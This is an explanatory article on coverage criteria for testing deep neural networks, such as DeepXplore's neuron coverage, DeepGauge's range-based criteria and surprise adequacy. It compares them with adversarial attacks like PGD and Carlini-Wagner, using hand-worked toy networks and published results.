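# Coverage criteria for testing deep neural networks and their relation to adversarial attacks

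## Test coverage, neural networks and adversarial examples

A coverage criterion for a deep neural network lists the things inside the network that a test suite, the set of test inputs, must exercise. Coverage is the share of that list that the suite exercises. Programmers have measured the coverage of ordinary code since the 1960s. In 2017 researchers applied the idea to neural networks, which were already steering experimental cars and distinguishing malware from harmless files. Testers usually hold back part of a labelled dataset and count the network's correct answers on it. That score does not measure how much of the network's behaviour the held-back inputs exercised, which coverage criteria are meant to measure.

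An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. By 2016, researchers already had attacks that could produce such examples almost at will, which gave them a way to find a network's mistakes. Much of the dispute about coverage criteria is over whether they add anything to these attacks.

### Code coverage on five lines

The function below, a toy, sets a braking force from a car's speed and its gap to the car ahead.

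```
def brake(speed, gap):
    ratio = speed / gap
    if ratio > 1:
        force = 10 * ratio
    return force
```

The call brake(30, 10) gives a ratio of 3, meets the condition, sets the force to 30 and returns it. This single test runs all five lines, so statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the test suite runs, is 100%. The function still has a bug, because the call brake(10, 30) skips the fourth line and leaves the variable "force" without a value. The program then crashes at the fifth line, which returns that variable.

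Branch coverage is stricter because it counts both outcomes of every condition. A full score needs one test in which the ratio exceeds 1 and one in which it does not, and any suite with such a pair runs into the crash. Every suite with full branch coverage here also has full statement coverage, while the reverse fails, as brake(30, 10) has just shown. Testers express this by saying that branch coverage subsumes statement coverage. (Safety-critical avionics software often has to meet a stricter criterion still, modified condition/decision coverage or MC/DC, which has a counterpart for networks.)

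Suppose the programmer repairs the function by setting the force to 0 at the start. The calls brake(30, 10) and brake(10, 30) now both succeed and cover every branch, but brake(30, 0) still divides by zero. Tests can run a line many times and still miss a fault that depends on one particular value. Coverage mostly shows where the tests cannot have exposed a fault, which is on any line they never ran.

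### A small network, computed by hand

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

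An example network sorts two-pixel images into class A or class B. The pixel brightnesses, x1 and x2, lie between 0 and 1. The network has three hidden neurons, h1 to h3, and two outputs, zA and zB. The larger output decides the class.

| Unit | Formula | Input (0.6, 0.4) | Input (0.4, 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h2 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.2 | 0 |
| h3 | ReLU(x2 − x1) | 0 | 0.2 |
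| zA | 3 · h2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| zB | h1 + h3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The weights of h2, for instance, are 1 and −1, and its bias is 0. For the input (0.6, 0.4), its sum is 0.2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The sum for h3 is −0.2, which ReLU changes to 0. The outputs are 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for A and 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 for B, so the network narrowly classifies the input as A. This whole calculation is one forward pass. The raw outputs are called logits, and a classifier usually ends with the softmax function, which converts them into probabilities, here about 52.5% for A and 47.5% for B.

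The two inputs in the table get different answers and switch on different neurons. Their activation patterns, the records of which neurons are on and which are off, are on-on-off and on-off-on. Yet both inputs ran all of the same code, a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negatives with zero. Code coverage carries almost no information about a network because what the network has learned is in its weights, and every input runs every line. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the systems they tested, one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

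To solve this, they counted neurons instead of lines. In their analogy, each neuron in a network works on the output of earlier neurons, as each statement in a program works on the output of earlier statements. A neuron that outputs zero has no influence on later neurons, much as a skipped line has no influence on the program's result. The analogy is loose because a line either runs or doesn't, while a neuron's activation is a number, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the neuron counts as exercised.

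### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

For an image x, a classifier C and a wrong class t, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the attacker's problem as finding a change δ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \delta \rVert_p \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The last condition keeps every pixel within the range of a valid image. The distance is one of the Lp family, in which

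$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. These distances approximate how similar two images look to a person, though Carlini and Wagner concede that none does so perfectly. Many studies fix a budget ε rather than minimizing the distance, and look for any change δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε that makes the network's answer wrong. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as fractions such as 4/255 or 8/255.

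Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack for the version with a budget. It rests on the loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label y. The gradient of L with respect to the input gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the loss rise. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD central to both attack and defence. With the weights written as θ and the set of allowed changes as S, one step is

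$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here t is the step number and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed point when a step exceeds the budget.

On the two-pixel network the whole attack fits in a paragraph. Let the input (0.6, 0.4) truly belong to class A, and let the budget be 0.02 per pixel. As long as h1 and h2 are on and h3 is off, A's lead over B is

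$$z_A - z_B = 3(x_1-x_2) - (x_1+x_2-0.5) = 2x_1 - 4x_2 + 0.5,$$

which is 0.1 at the starting point. The loss rises when the lead falls, so each step lowers x1 and raises x2. With α = 0.01, the attack moves to (0.59, 0.41), where the lead is 0.04, and then to (0.58, 0.42), where it is −0.02 and the answer has become B. A further step would break the budget, and the projection would bring it back to the same corner.

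The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks instead for the nearest failure. The condition C(x+δ) = t is awkward for a gradient method, because a class label jumps from one value to another and has no useful slope. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty f and solve

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \delta \rVert_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big),$$

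where Z(x') holds the logits. With κ = 0 the penalty is positive while some other class beats the target and zero once the target has caught up. A larger κ pushes on until the wrong answer leads by that margin. The constant c sets the exchange rate between a small change and a successful one, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still succeeds. The form of f matters a good deal. Carlini and Wagner tried seven and found a factor of three between the best and the worst in the quality of the resulting examples. Their L2 version squares the distance term. On the toy network it would settle near (0.59, 0.42), where A and B tie, at a straight-line distance of 0.022 from the original. PGD's corner lies 0.028 away.

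Defences have reduced neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks but have not removed it. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) selected four high-performing ImageNet classifiers, all trained to resist attack. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255, the strongest classifier's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 62.3% and the weakest's from 71.0% to 42.2%. The attack was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four methods, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes as widely accepted in the field as a strong standard evaluation.

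### Testing, attacking and proving

A classifier is locally robust at a point x, for a distance Lp and a radius ε, if

$$C(x') = C(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x \rVert_p \le \epsilon .$$

The property is defined for a single input, x. A network can satisfy it while misclassifying x, as long as it gives all nearby inputs the same wrong label, so studies normally count only inputs that the network classifies correctly.

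The two-pixel network is small enough that we can prove its answer stays the same throughout a region. In the square of L∞ radius 0.01 around (0.6, 0.4), the sums that feed the three hidden neurons stay within 0.02 of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2, so no neuron switches on or off and the formula for A's lead holds throughout. The lead is smallest at the corner (0.59, 0.41), where it is 0.04, so the answer is A at every point in the square. Proving mathematically that a property holds over a whole region is called formal verification. In a real network, thousands of neurons may switch inside the region, so such proofs require a lot of computation.

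With the radius at 0.02 the property is false, and PGD found a counterexample in two steps. An attack searches for one failure near a given input, and finding one proves the property false. Testing runs the network on finitely many inputs and relies on an oracle (whatever decides that an answer is wrong) to identify failures. The wrong answers fill one sixty-fourth of the larger square, all in one corner, so twenty tests drawn at random from the square would all miss them nearly three times in four.

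A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness, and proofs a lower bound. Their main example was defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their new attacks succeeded on every image. To check whether PGD was missing much stronger adversarial examples, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, but they allow that there may be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods do not find.

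RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, shows the gap between the two bounds. Its table for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, sets the budget at 8/255. One network there classifies 32.64% of images correctly under AutoAttack and has a proof for 32.24%. For the remaining 0.4%, the attack found no failure, but there is no proof. That network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and the much more accurate networks at the top of the table have only attack results. Those results can drop under a stronger attack, as when one leading network fell from 75.28% to 73.10%. A network trained without any defence scores 94.78% on ordinary images and 0.0% under attack, which no stronger method could lower.

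Coverage-guided testing cannot prove that a network is free of errors, whatever score it reaches. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers and describes a common procedure. A tool starts with a set of inputs, alters them repeatedly, uses the coverage they add to decide what to alter next, and stops when it reaches a target score or runs out of computing budget. The procedure is based on the assumption that exploring more of the network makes finding errors more likely. The survey lists the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

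The toy network shows why the link between coverage and robustness is in doubt. The two inputs in the table together activate all three hidden neurons, so the test suite has full neuron coverage. Both are classified correctly if the second belongs to B. The misclassified input at (0.58, 0.42) has the same activation pattern as the correctly classified input beside it, so even a finer criterion that recorded whole patterns would not have required testing it. One contrived failure in a network with three hidden neurons does not establish whether high coverage predicts robustness in large networks, which requires experiments.

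Coverage criteria also differ in how much computation they require. The toy network has three neurons to cover but eight activation patterns, and the number of patterns doubles with every neuron added. Two of the eight patterns are impossible because h2 and h3 can never be on together, so no set of tests can reach full pattern coverage. A criterion that requires more computation should make testing more thorough, but that is hard to show without an independent measure of thoroughness.

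Coverage-guided testing differs from an attack in how far it can move from a starting input. An attack makes changes too small to alter the right answer, so it needs no separate oracle to judge the network's output. A coverage-guided tool can make larger changes to look for behaviour that no earlier input has triggered, but then somebody or something must decide what the right answer is. If the tool avoids this problem by staying close to its starting inputs, the failures it finds are adversarial examples, and an attack built to find them directly may well be faster.

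## DeepXplore: counting activated neurons

Pei and colleagues devised neuron coverage for their tool DeepXplore. The tool starts from unlabelled inputs, such as frames from a car's windscreen camera, and alters each one until several networks trained for the same task disagree, while also trying to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. It relies on this disagreement instead of a human judge, so it can make visible changes that an ordinary attack has to avoid.

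### The formula, and three inputs by hand

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one input in the test suite T:

$$NC(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\,\}\big|}{|N|}$$

N is the set of all neurons and out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n for input x. The 2017 paper prints "for all x" where this formula has "there exists an x". That is almost certainly a slip, because "for all x" would count only the neurons that every test activates, and adding a test could never raise the score. The paper's evaluation counts a neuron as covered once a single input takes it above the threshold, and *TensorFuzz* (2018), which describes a later testing tool, restates full coverage as every hidden unit being positive for some input.

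Layers often produce values in different ranges, which makes one threshold for the whole network hard to choose. In such cases Pei and colleagues rescale each layer, separately for each input, so that its values run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{out}'(n,x) = \frac{\mathrm{out}(n,x) - \min_m \mathrm{out}(m,x)}{\max_m \mathrm{out}(m,x) - \min_m \mathrm{out}(m,x)},$$

where m runs over the neurons in the same layer as n. The most active neuron in a layer now always scores 1 and the least active always scores 0, so the threshold measures how active a neuron is compared with its neighbours. *DeepTest* (2017), which applied neuron coverage to self-driving cars, also scales each output by its layer before applying one threshold to the whole network. Implementations differ in the details. In image networks a single filter produces a whole grid of outputs, and MathWorks' *Neuron Coverage for Deep Learning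 Networks*, which follows DeepXplore, averages over the grid and takes the absolute value before comparing it with the threshold.

The network below keeps the three hidden neurons of the earlier two-pixel example and adds a second hidden layer, g1 to g3. The count excludes the output layer, leaving six neurons. Each cell gives the activation and then its rescaled value.

| Neuron | Formula | Input (0.6, 0.4) | Input (0.4, 0.6) | Input (0.9, 0.8) |
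| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h1 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.2 → 1 |
| h2 | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 0.1 → 0.08 |
| h3 | ReLU(x2 − x1) | 0 → 0 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| g1 | ReLU(h1 + h2) | 0.7 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.71 | 1.3 → 1 |
| g2 | ReLU(h1 + h3) | 0.5 → 0.71 | 0.7 → 1 | 1.2 → 0.91 |
| g3 | ReLU(h1 − 1) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0.2 → 0 |

With raw activations and a threshold of 0, the input (0.6, 0.4) activates h1, h2, g1 and g2, which is four of the six neurons, or 66.7% coverage. Adding (0.4, 0.6) covers h3 and raises coverage to 83.3%. Adding the bright image (0.9, 0.8) covers g3 and raises coverage to 100%.

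Rescaling the values lowers the three inputs' coverage from 100% to 83.3% at the same threshold. The neuron g3 fires for the bright image, but it is the least active in its layer, so rescaling sets it to 0. No input can cover g3, because it can never exceed g1 or g2. At a threshold of 0.75, which Pei and colleagues used in one of their experiments, only h1, g1 and g2 count, and coverage is 50%.

### The joint objective

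Suppose that several networks F1 to Fn all assign a starting input, called a seed, to the class c. DeepXplore picks one network Fj at random, picks a neuron n that no test has activated yet, and changes the input x so as to increase

$$\mathrm{obj}(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here Fk(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and fn(x) is the activation of neuron n. The objective grows when the other networks become more confident in the original answer, when Fj becomes less confident in it, and when the idle neuron n becomes more active. The constants λ1 and λ2 set the relative weight of these parts and were 1 and 0.1 in most of the image experiments.

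Suppose three networks each give a photograph of a red car a probability of 0.9 for "car", and the only other class is "face". With λ1 set to 1 and the neuron term left out, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. After a few steps, two networks might give "car" a probability of 0.8 and the chosen network 0.3, which raises the objective to 1.3. The chosen network now classifies the photograph as a face while the others still classify it as a car, so the tool saves the altered photograph as a test.

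Using disagreement as the oracle is an old technique called differential testing, which programmers have applied to C compilers, PDF viewers and other software that exists in several versions. If two programs meant to do the same job give different results on the same input, at least one has a fault. The method needs at least two networks for the task, and it misses any input on which all of them make the same mistake. Pei and colleagues consider that unlikely because most networks are built and trained independently. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, are less confident, because one group of experts may build all the available networks with the same methods and repeat the same errors. When they ran the method, it passed some shared mistakes as correct and reported some correct answers as errors.

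The search can also fail when the networks are too similar. Pei and colleagues compared versions of LeNet-1, a small network for handwritten digits, whose training sets differed by a known number of images out of 60,000. When the sets differed by 10,000 images, the search took 257 steps on average to find a disagreement, but when they differed by one image, it found none in 1,000 steps.

### Gradient ascent with constraints

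DeepXplore computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the input, keeping the weights fixed, and moves the input a step of size s in that direction. It repeats this until the chosen network's prediction differs from the others'. Then it stores the input, records which neurons the input activated, and goes on to the next seed. It keeps cycling through the seeds until coverage reaches a target. Only inputs that cause a disagreement count towards that target.

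When the neurons are ReLUs and the threshold is 0, the coverage term provides no gradient for activating an inactive neuron. In the example network, h3 receives −0.2 for the input (0.6, 0.4), so a small change to either pixel leaves its output at 0 and its gradient is zero. h3 gets close to firing only if the rest of the objective happens to move the input in the right direction. A higher threshold helps because neurons that are slightly active but still below the threshold have a usable gradient.

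Before each step, the tool modifies the gradient so that the new input stays realistic. For images, Pei and colleagues wrote three such rules:

- Lighting: every pixel changes by the same amount. The image gets brighter if the average of the gradient is positive and darker if it is negative.
- A single obstruction: only the pixels inside one small rectangle may change, though the tool can place the rectangle anywhere.
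- Dirt on the lens: the changes fall on several tiny patches, and pixels there can only get darker.

Malware needs different rules. For Android apps, the tool may add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's components and permissions, but may not delete any because that might break the app. For PDF files, each feature has its own limits.

The lighting rule restricts the search from thousands of pixels to one number, the brightness, so the gradient determines only whether the image becomes brighter or darker. All the image experiments used this rule alone, apart from a gallery of sample pictures. They still found failures, including a driving network that correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same frame.

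Removing the other networks and the idle neuron from DeepXplore's objective leaves an ordinary gradient-based attack, much like PGD but without a budget ε on the total change. DeepXplore was new in using other networks as the oracle, rewarding the activation of idle neurons, and replacing an Lp distance with rules about plausible scenes. Because of this oracle, DeepXplore has to find an image that fools some networks and not others, whereas an attack can succeed with an image that fools every network.

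### Fifteen networks

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, with 132,057 neurons in total. ResNet50, an image classifier, accounts for 94,059 of them. They ran everything on a laptop with a graphics card, and DeepXplore found a failing test within a second on average.

| Dataset | Neurons in each network | Coverage by 10 random inputs (t = 0.75) | Disagreements found from 2,000 seeds | Time to full coverage | Seeds for full coverage |
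| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 52; 148; 268 | 32.7%; 33.1%; 25.7% | 1,073; 1,968; 827 | 6.6–7.6 s | 9 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 14,888; 16,168; 94,059 | 1.5%; 1.1%; 0.3% | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 | 42.7–45.3 s | 35 |
| Udacity driving frames | 1,560; 1,560; 844 | 2.5%; 3.1%; 3.9% | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 | 9.8–12.3 s | 12 |
| PDF malware | 402; 602; 802 | 19.8%; 17.3%; 17.3% | 1,103; 789; 1,253 | 23.2–31.1 s | 6 |
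| Android malware | 402; 102; 212 | 16.8%; 10%; 28.6% | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 | 152.9–196.4 s | 16 |

For digits, photographs and driving, "full coverage" excludes the fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Pei and colleagues left these layers out because some neurons in them were very hard to activate.

Pei and colleagues compared DeepXplore with other sources of tests by giving each method the same number of inputs, equal to 1% of the original test set, and varying the threshold. DeepXplore's neuron coverage was on average 34.4% higher than that of random test inputs and 33.2% higher than that of adversarial inputs from an early gradient-based attack, so the attack covered hardly more than random selection. Pei and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial examples reveal only one kind of error. That conclusion assumes that neuron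 coverage is a good measure of how varied the errors are, which is itself in question.

Pei and colleagues measured the coverage term's contribution more directly on MNIST by running the tool three times with λ2 at 1 and three times with λ2 at 0, which switches the term off. At a threshold of 0.25, the term raised neuron coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, for example from 69.4% to 70.6%. The tool therefore reached nearly all of its coverage on these networks without the term. The term also reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%, a drawback that later experiments on adding neuron coverage to attacks examined more fully.

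In exchange, DeepXplore reports more diverse tests, with a diversity score 7% to 30% higher. The score is the average L1 distance between a generated image and its seed, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. Under the lighting rule, all pixels change by the same amount, so the score mostly reflects how much brighter or darker the image became. A higher score is weak evidence that the tests found different faults.

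The headline retraining gain of "up to 3%" comes only from the three MNIST networks. Pei and colleagues added 100 generated images to the 60,000 training images, labelled each by the networks' majority vote, and trained for five more epochs, or passes through the data. Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with 100 random or adversarial images. But the paper lists these networks at 98.33% to 98.96% accuracy, so a 3% advantage is possible only if the networks retrained on random or adversarial images ended up well below those figures.

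DeepXplore can also help find mislabelled training data, a use that depends more on disagreement between networks than on coverage. Pei and colleagues trained one digit-recognition network on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled 1. They generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

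### A neuron is not a branch

Pei and colleagues justify counting activated neurons by arguing that each neuron tends to learn its own feature of the input. Their evidence comes from a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit had 74.2 active neurons in common on average, and two images of different digits had 45.9, although each image activated about 84 neurons in both cases. This shows that activations carry information about the class, but not that activating each neuron once will exercise everything the network has learned.

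An example in *DeepXplore* shows how tests can cover every neuron and still miss an error. A network has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, and it mistakes a clown for a car because random tests rarely include a red nose. But an ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red one, so those two pictures satisfy the criterion without a clown. *DeepTest* relies on a similar assumption when it treats inputs with similar neuron coverage as equivalent for testing. The two-pixel network described earlier is a counterexample, since it gives a correct and an incorrect answer with identical activation patterns.

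Neuron coverage also never requires a neuron to be off, whereas branch coverage requires both outcomes of a condition. In the worked example, the suite scores 100% even though none of its three images is dark enough to switch h1 off. Neuron coverage is therefore more comparable to statement coverage, which missed the crash in the braking function. Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) argue in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that it falls short even of statement coverage.

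Their evidence was an experiment on ten MNIST networks with between 152 and 378 hidden neurons each. For each network they picked 25 test images at random and replaced every completely black pixel with a value between 0 and 0.1 to raise coverage. With a threshold of 0, coverage came close to 100% on all ten networks, but the images included no adversarial examples. Sun and colleagues' own test generator did find adversarial examples for every network, though it allowed a generous distance from the original image.

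Later accounts often don't mention that pixels were altered. Sekhon and Fleming, for instance, describe the suite as 25 random test inputs. The experiment shows that a tester can reach full coverage with few inputs, though it might take a few more if the images are unaltered. Using DeepXplore's own code, Sekhon and Fleming reached 100% coverage of LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0 with only two generated inputs, and the tool went on to find many more failures after that. In the original evaluation, between 6 and 35 seeds had been enough for full coverage on every dataset.

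The threshold explains most of this. If a neuron exceeds the threshold on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that k independently drawn inputs all fail to activate it is

$$(1-p)^k.$$

After 25 tests, a neuron that fires on 30% of inputs has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of still being uncovered, while one that fires on 1% of inputs has a 78% chance. At a threshold of 0, a ReLU neuron counts as activated whenever its weighted sum is positive, so most neurons fire on a large share of inputs and coverage soon reaches 100%. Raising the threshold makes every neuron fire on fewer inputs. Two inputs cover all of LeNet-1's neurons at a threshold of 0, but the full set of 10,000 MNIST test images covers only 57.7% of them at 0.75.

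A coverage score therefore means little without its threshold, and it also depends on whether a neuron must exceed the threshold or only reach it. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), which applies fuzzing to machine-learning models for neurostimulation, counts a neuron as activated when its value is at least the threshold. With that rule and a threshold of 0, any single input would cover an entire ReLU network. Researchers later encountered saturation again on language models.

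Choosing a high threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Some of the 42.3% of LeNet-1's neurons that stay uncovered at 0.75 may respond to rare inputs worth testing. Others may never exceed 0.75 on any realistic digit, so a search could activate them only with images unlike those the network was built to read. A single threshold for the whole network can't separate the two groups, because the activation level that counts as unusually high differs from neuron to neuron.

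## DeepGauge and surprise adequacy: measuring tests against the training data

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) gives each neuron its own range instead of setting one threshold for the whole network. The range runs from the neuron's lowest to its highest activation on the training set, as recorded after training. Coverage then depends on where a test's activations fall, inside or outside those ranges. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) also starts from the training data, but it considers many neurons together and measures how far a test's activations lie from those of the training images.

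Ranges from the training data also make activations comparable across images, because the ranges stay the same for every test. DeepXplore rescales the activations for each image separately, so a value of 0.3 can stand for a strong activation in one image and a weak one in another.

### Four criteria and one neuron

k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and counts the sections that at least one test reaches:

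$$KMNC(T) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} \big|\{\,i : \exists x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) \in S_i^n\,\}\big|}{k\,|N|},$$

where $S_i^n$ is the i-th section of neuron n's range. Ma and colleagues set k to 1,000 or 10,000.

Two further criteria count activations outside the range. Let U be the set of neurons that at least one test takes above their training maximum, and L the set that at least one test takes below their training minimum. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper side, while neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts both:

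$$SNAC(T) = \frac{|U|}{|N|}, \qquad NBC(T) = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2\,|N|}.$$

Suppose a ReLU neuron's activations ranged from 0 to 10 during training and k is 5, so each section is 2 wide. We run six tests one after another.

| Test activation | Where it falls | KMNC so far | SNAC so far | NBC so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | section 0–2 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.9 | section 0–2 again | 20% | 0% | 0% |
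| 5.0 | section 4–6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 7.3 | section 6–8 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.4 | above the range | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| 30 | above the range again | 60% | 100% | 50% |

Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 would be complete after the first test, but KMNC still has two uncovered sections after six tests. The last test also shows that an activation of 30 counts no more than one of 11.4, although it is much further from any activation seen in training. Kim and colleagues criticise this limitation.

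NBC can't rise above 50% here because a ReLU never outputs less than 0. Ma and colleagues noticed that SNAC scores usually exceeded NBC scores and suspected that ReLU was the reason. Kim and colleagues' figures for Dave-2, a driving network, support this. NBC was half of SNAC at every step of the experiment, from 0.51% and 1.03% at the start to 6.60% and 13.21% at the end, so no test pushed any neuron below its training minimum.

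Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. It doesn't use the training ranges, and this k is a small number such as 1, 2 or 3. In the earlier six-neuron network, h1, g1 and g2 are each the most active neuron in their layer for at least one of the three images, so top-1 coverage is 50%. These are the same three neurons that passed DeepXplore's rescaled threshold of 0.75. Ma and colleagues also count the distinct combinations of top neurons across layers, and there are two in this example.

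### Coverage after adding adversarial examples

Ma and colleagues measured the coverage of ordinary test images on five networks, then added an equal number of adversarial examples from one attack and measured again. This doubled the test suites from 10,000 to 20,000 images for the three networks that classify digits, and from 5,000 to 10,000 for the two ImageNet networks. They repeated this for four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small ones. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) raises the score of a chosen wrong class, usually by changing few pixels. The fourth was a version of the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack that limits the change to any one pixel.

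The table gives the coverage of the ordinary images in percent and the rise in percentage points after each attack, with k = 1,000 for KMNC and k = 1 for TKNC. JSMA failed to run on the ImageNet networks.

| Criterion | Network | Ordinary images | FGSM | BIM | JSMA | CW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KMNC | LeNet-1 | 64.5 | +10.3 | +3.6 | +13.2 | +8.3 |
| | LeNet-4 | 70.4 | +5.1 | +3.2 | +7.3 | +4.1 |
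| | LeNet-5 | 68.5 | +3.5 | +3.0 | +5.3 | +2.7 |
| | VGG-19 | 32.2 | +4.7 | +5.8 | – | +3.5 |
| | ResNet-50 | 43.0 | +4.5 | +4.8 | – | +4.4 |
| NBC | LeNet-1 | 43.3 | +3.8 | +5.7 | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| | LeNet-4 | 9.1 | +3.1 | +4.8 | +7.1 | +1.4 |
| | LeNet-5 | 8.6 | +1.9 | +3.0 | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| | VGG-19 | 2.8 | +5.9 | +4.6 | – | +0.1 |
| | ResNet-50 | 4.1 | +2.8 | +7.4 | – | +0.6 |
| SNAC | LeNet-1 | 38.5 | +3.8 | +7.7 | +3.8 | +1.9 |
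| | LeNet-4 | 13.5 | +2.7 | +5.4 | +14.2 | 0 |
| | LeNet-5 | 14.9 | +1.5 | +5.3 | +8.6 | 0 |
| | VGG-19 | 4.6 | +5.9 | +5.2 | – | +0.1 |
| | ResNet-50 | 4.7 | +2.3 | +8.4 | – | +0.7 |
| TKNC | LeNet-1 | 61.5 | 0 | 0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| | LeNet-4 | 62.2 | +1.3 | +2.7 | +4.0 | +2.7 |
| | LeNet-5 | 49.3 | +4.4 | +4.4 | +2.6 | +2.9 |
| | VGG-19 | 58.8 | +2.7 | +9.3 | – | +9.9 |
| | ResNet-50 | 26.8 | +3.5 | +2.3 | – | +2.7 |

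Nearly every entry is positive, and some increases are large relative to the starting value. On ResNet-50, adding BIM examples nearly tripled SNAC, from 4.7% to 13.1%. The LeNet-1 entries are coarse because the network has only 52 neurons, so each one accounts for 1.9 percentage points of SNAC. Ma and colleagues also measured DeepXplore's neuron coverage on the same images, at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75, and found that adding the adversarial examples hardly changed it. They considered this a weakness of neuron coverage because they thought a criterion should separate images that the network classifies correctly from images that it misclassifies.

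The CW results don't fit that argument well. Adding 10,000 CW examples did not change SNAC on LeNet-4 or LeNet-5, and adding 5,000 raised it by 0.1 points on VGG-19. Ma and colleagues suggest that CW makes smaller changes, which disturb the network's internal activity less. That is plausible, but it implies that SNAC responds to the size of the disturbance.

### Surprise as distance from the training data

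Kim and colleagues define the activation trace of an input x, written α(x), as the list of activations that x produces in a chosen set of neurons. An input is surprising if its trace lies far from the traces of the training images. They score surprise in two ways.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the new one. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve K on each training trace and averages the curves. If $X_c$ is the set of training images that the network assigns to the same class as x,

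$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{|X_c|} \sum_{x_i \in X_c} K_H\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big), \qquad LSA(x) = -\log \hat f(x),$$

where H sets the width of the curves. A trace in an empty region has a low density and therefore a high LSA. To keep the calculation feasible, Kim and colleagues use the neurons of one layer and drop those whose activations barely vary.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio of two distances. Let $x_a$ be the training image with the nearest trace among those that the network puts in the same class as x, and let $x_b$ be the one whose trace is nearest to that of $x_a$ among all other classes. Then

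$$DSA(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b) \rVert}.$$

DSA needs classes, so it doesn't apply to a network that outputs a steering angle.

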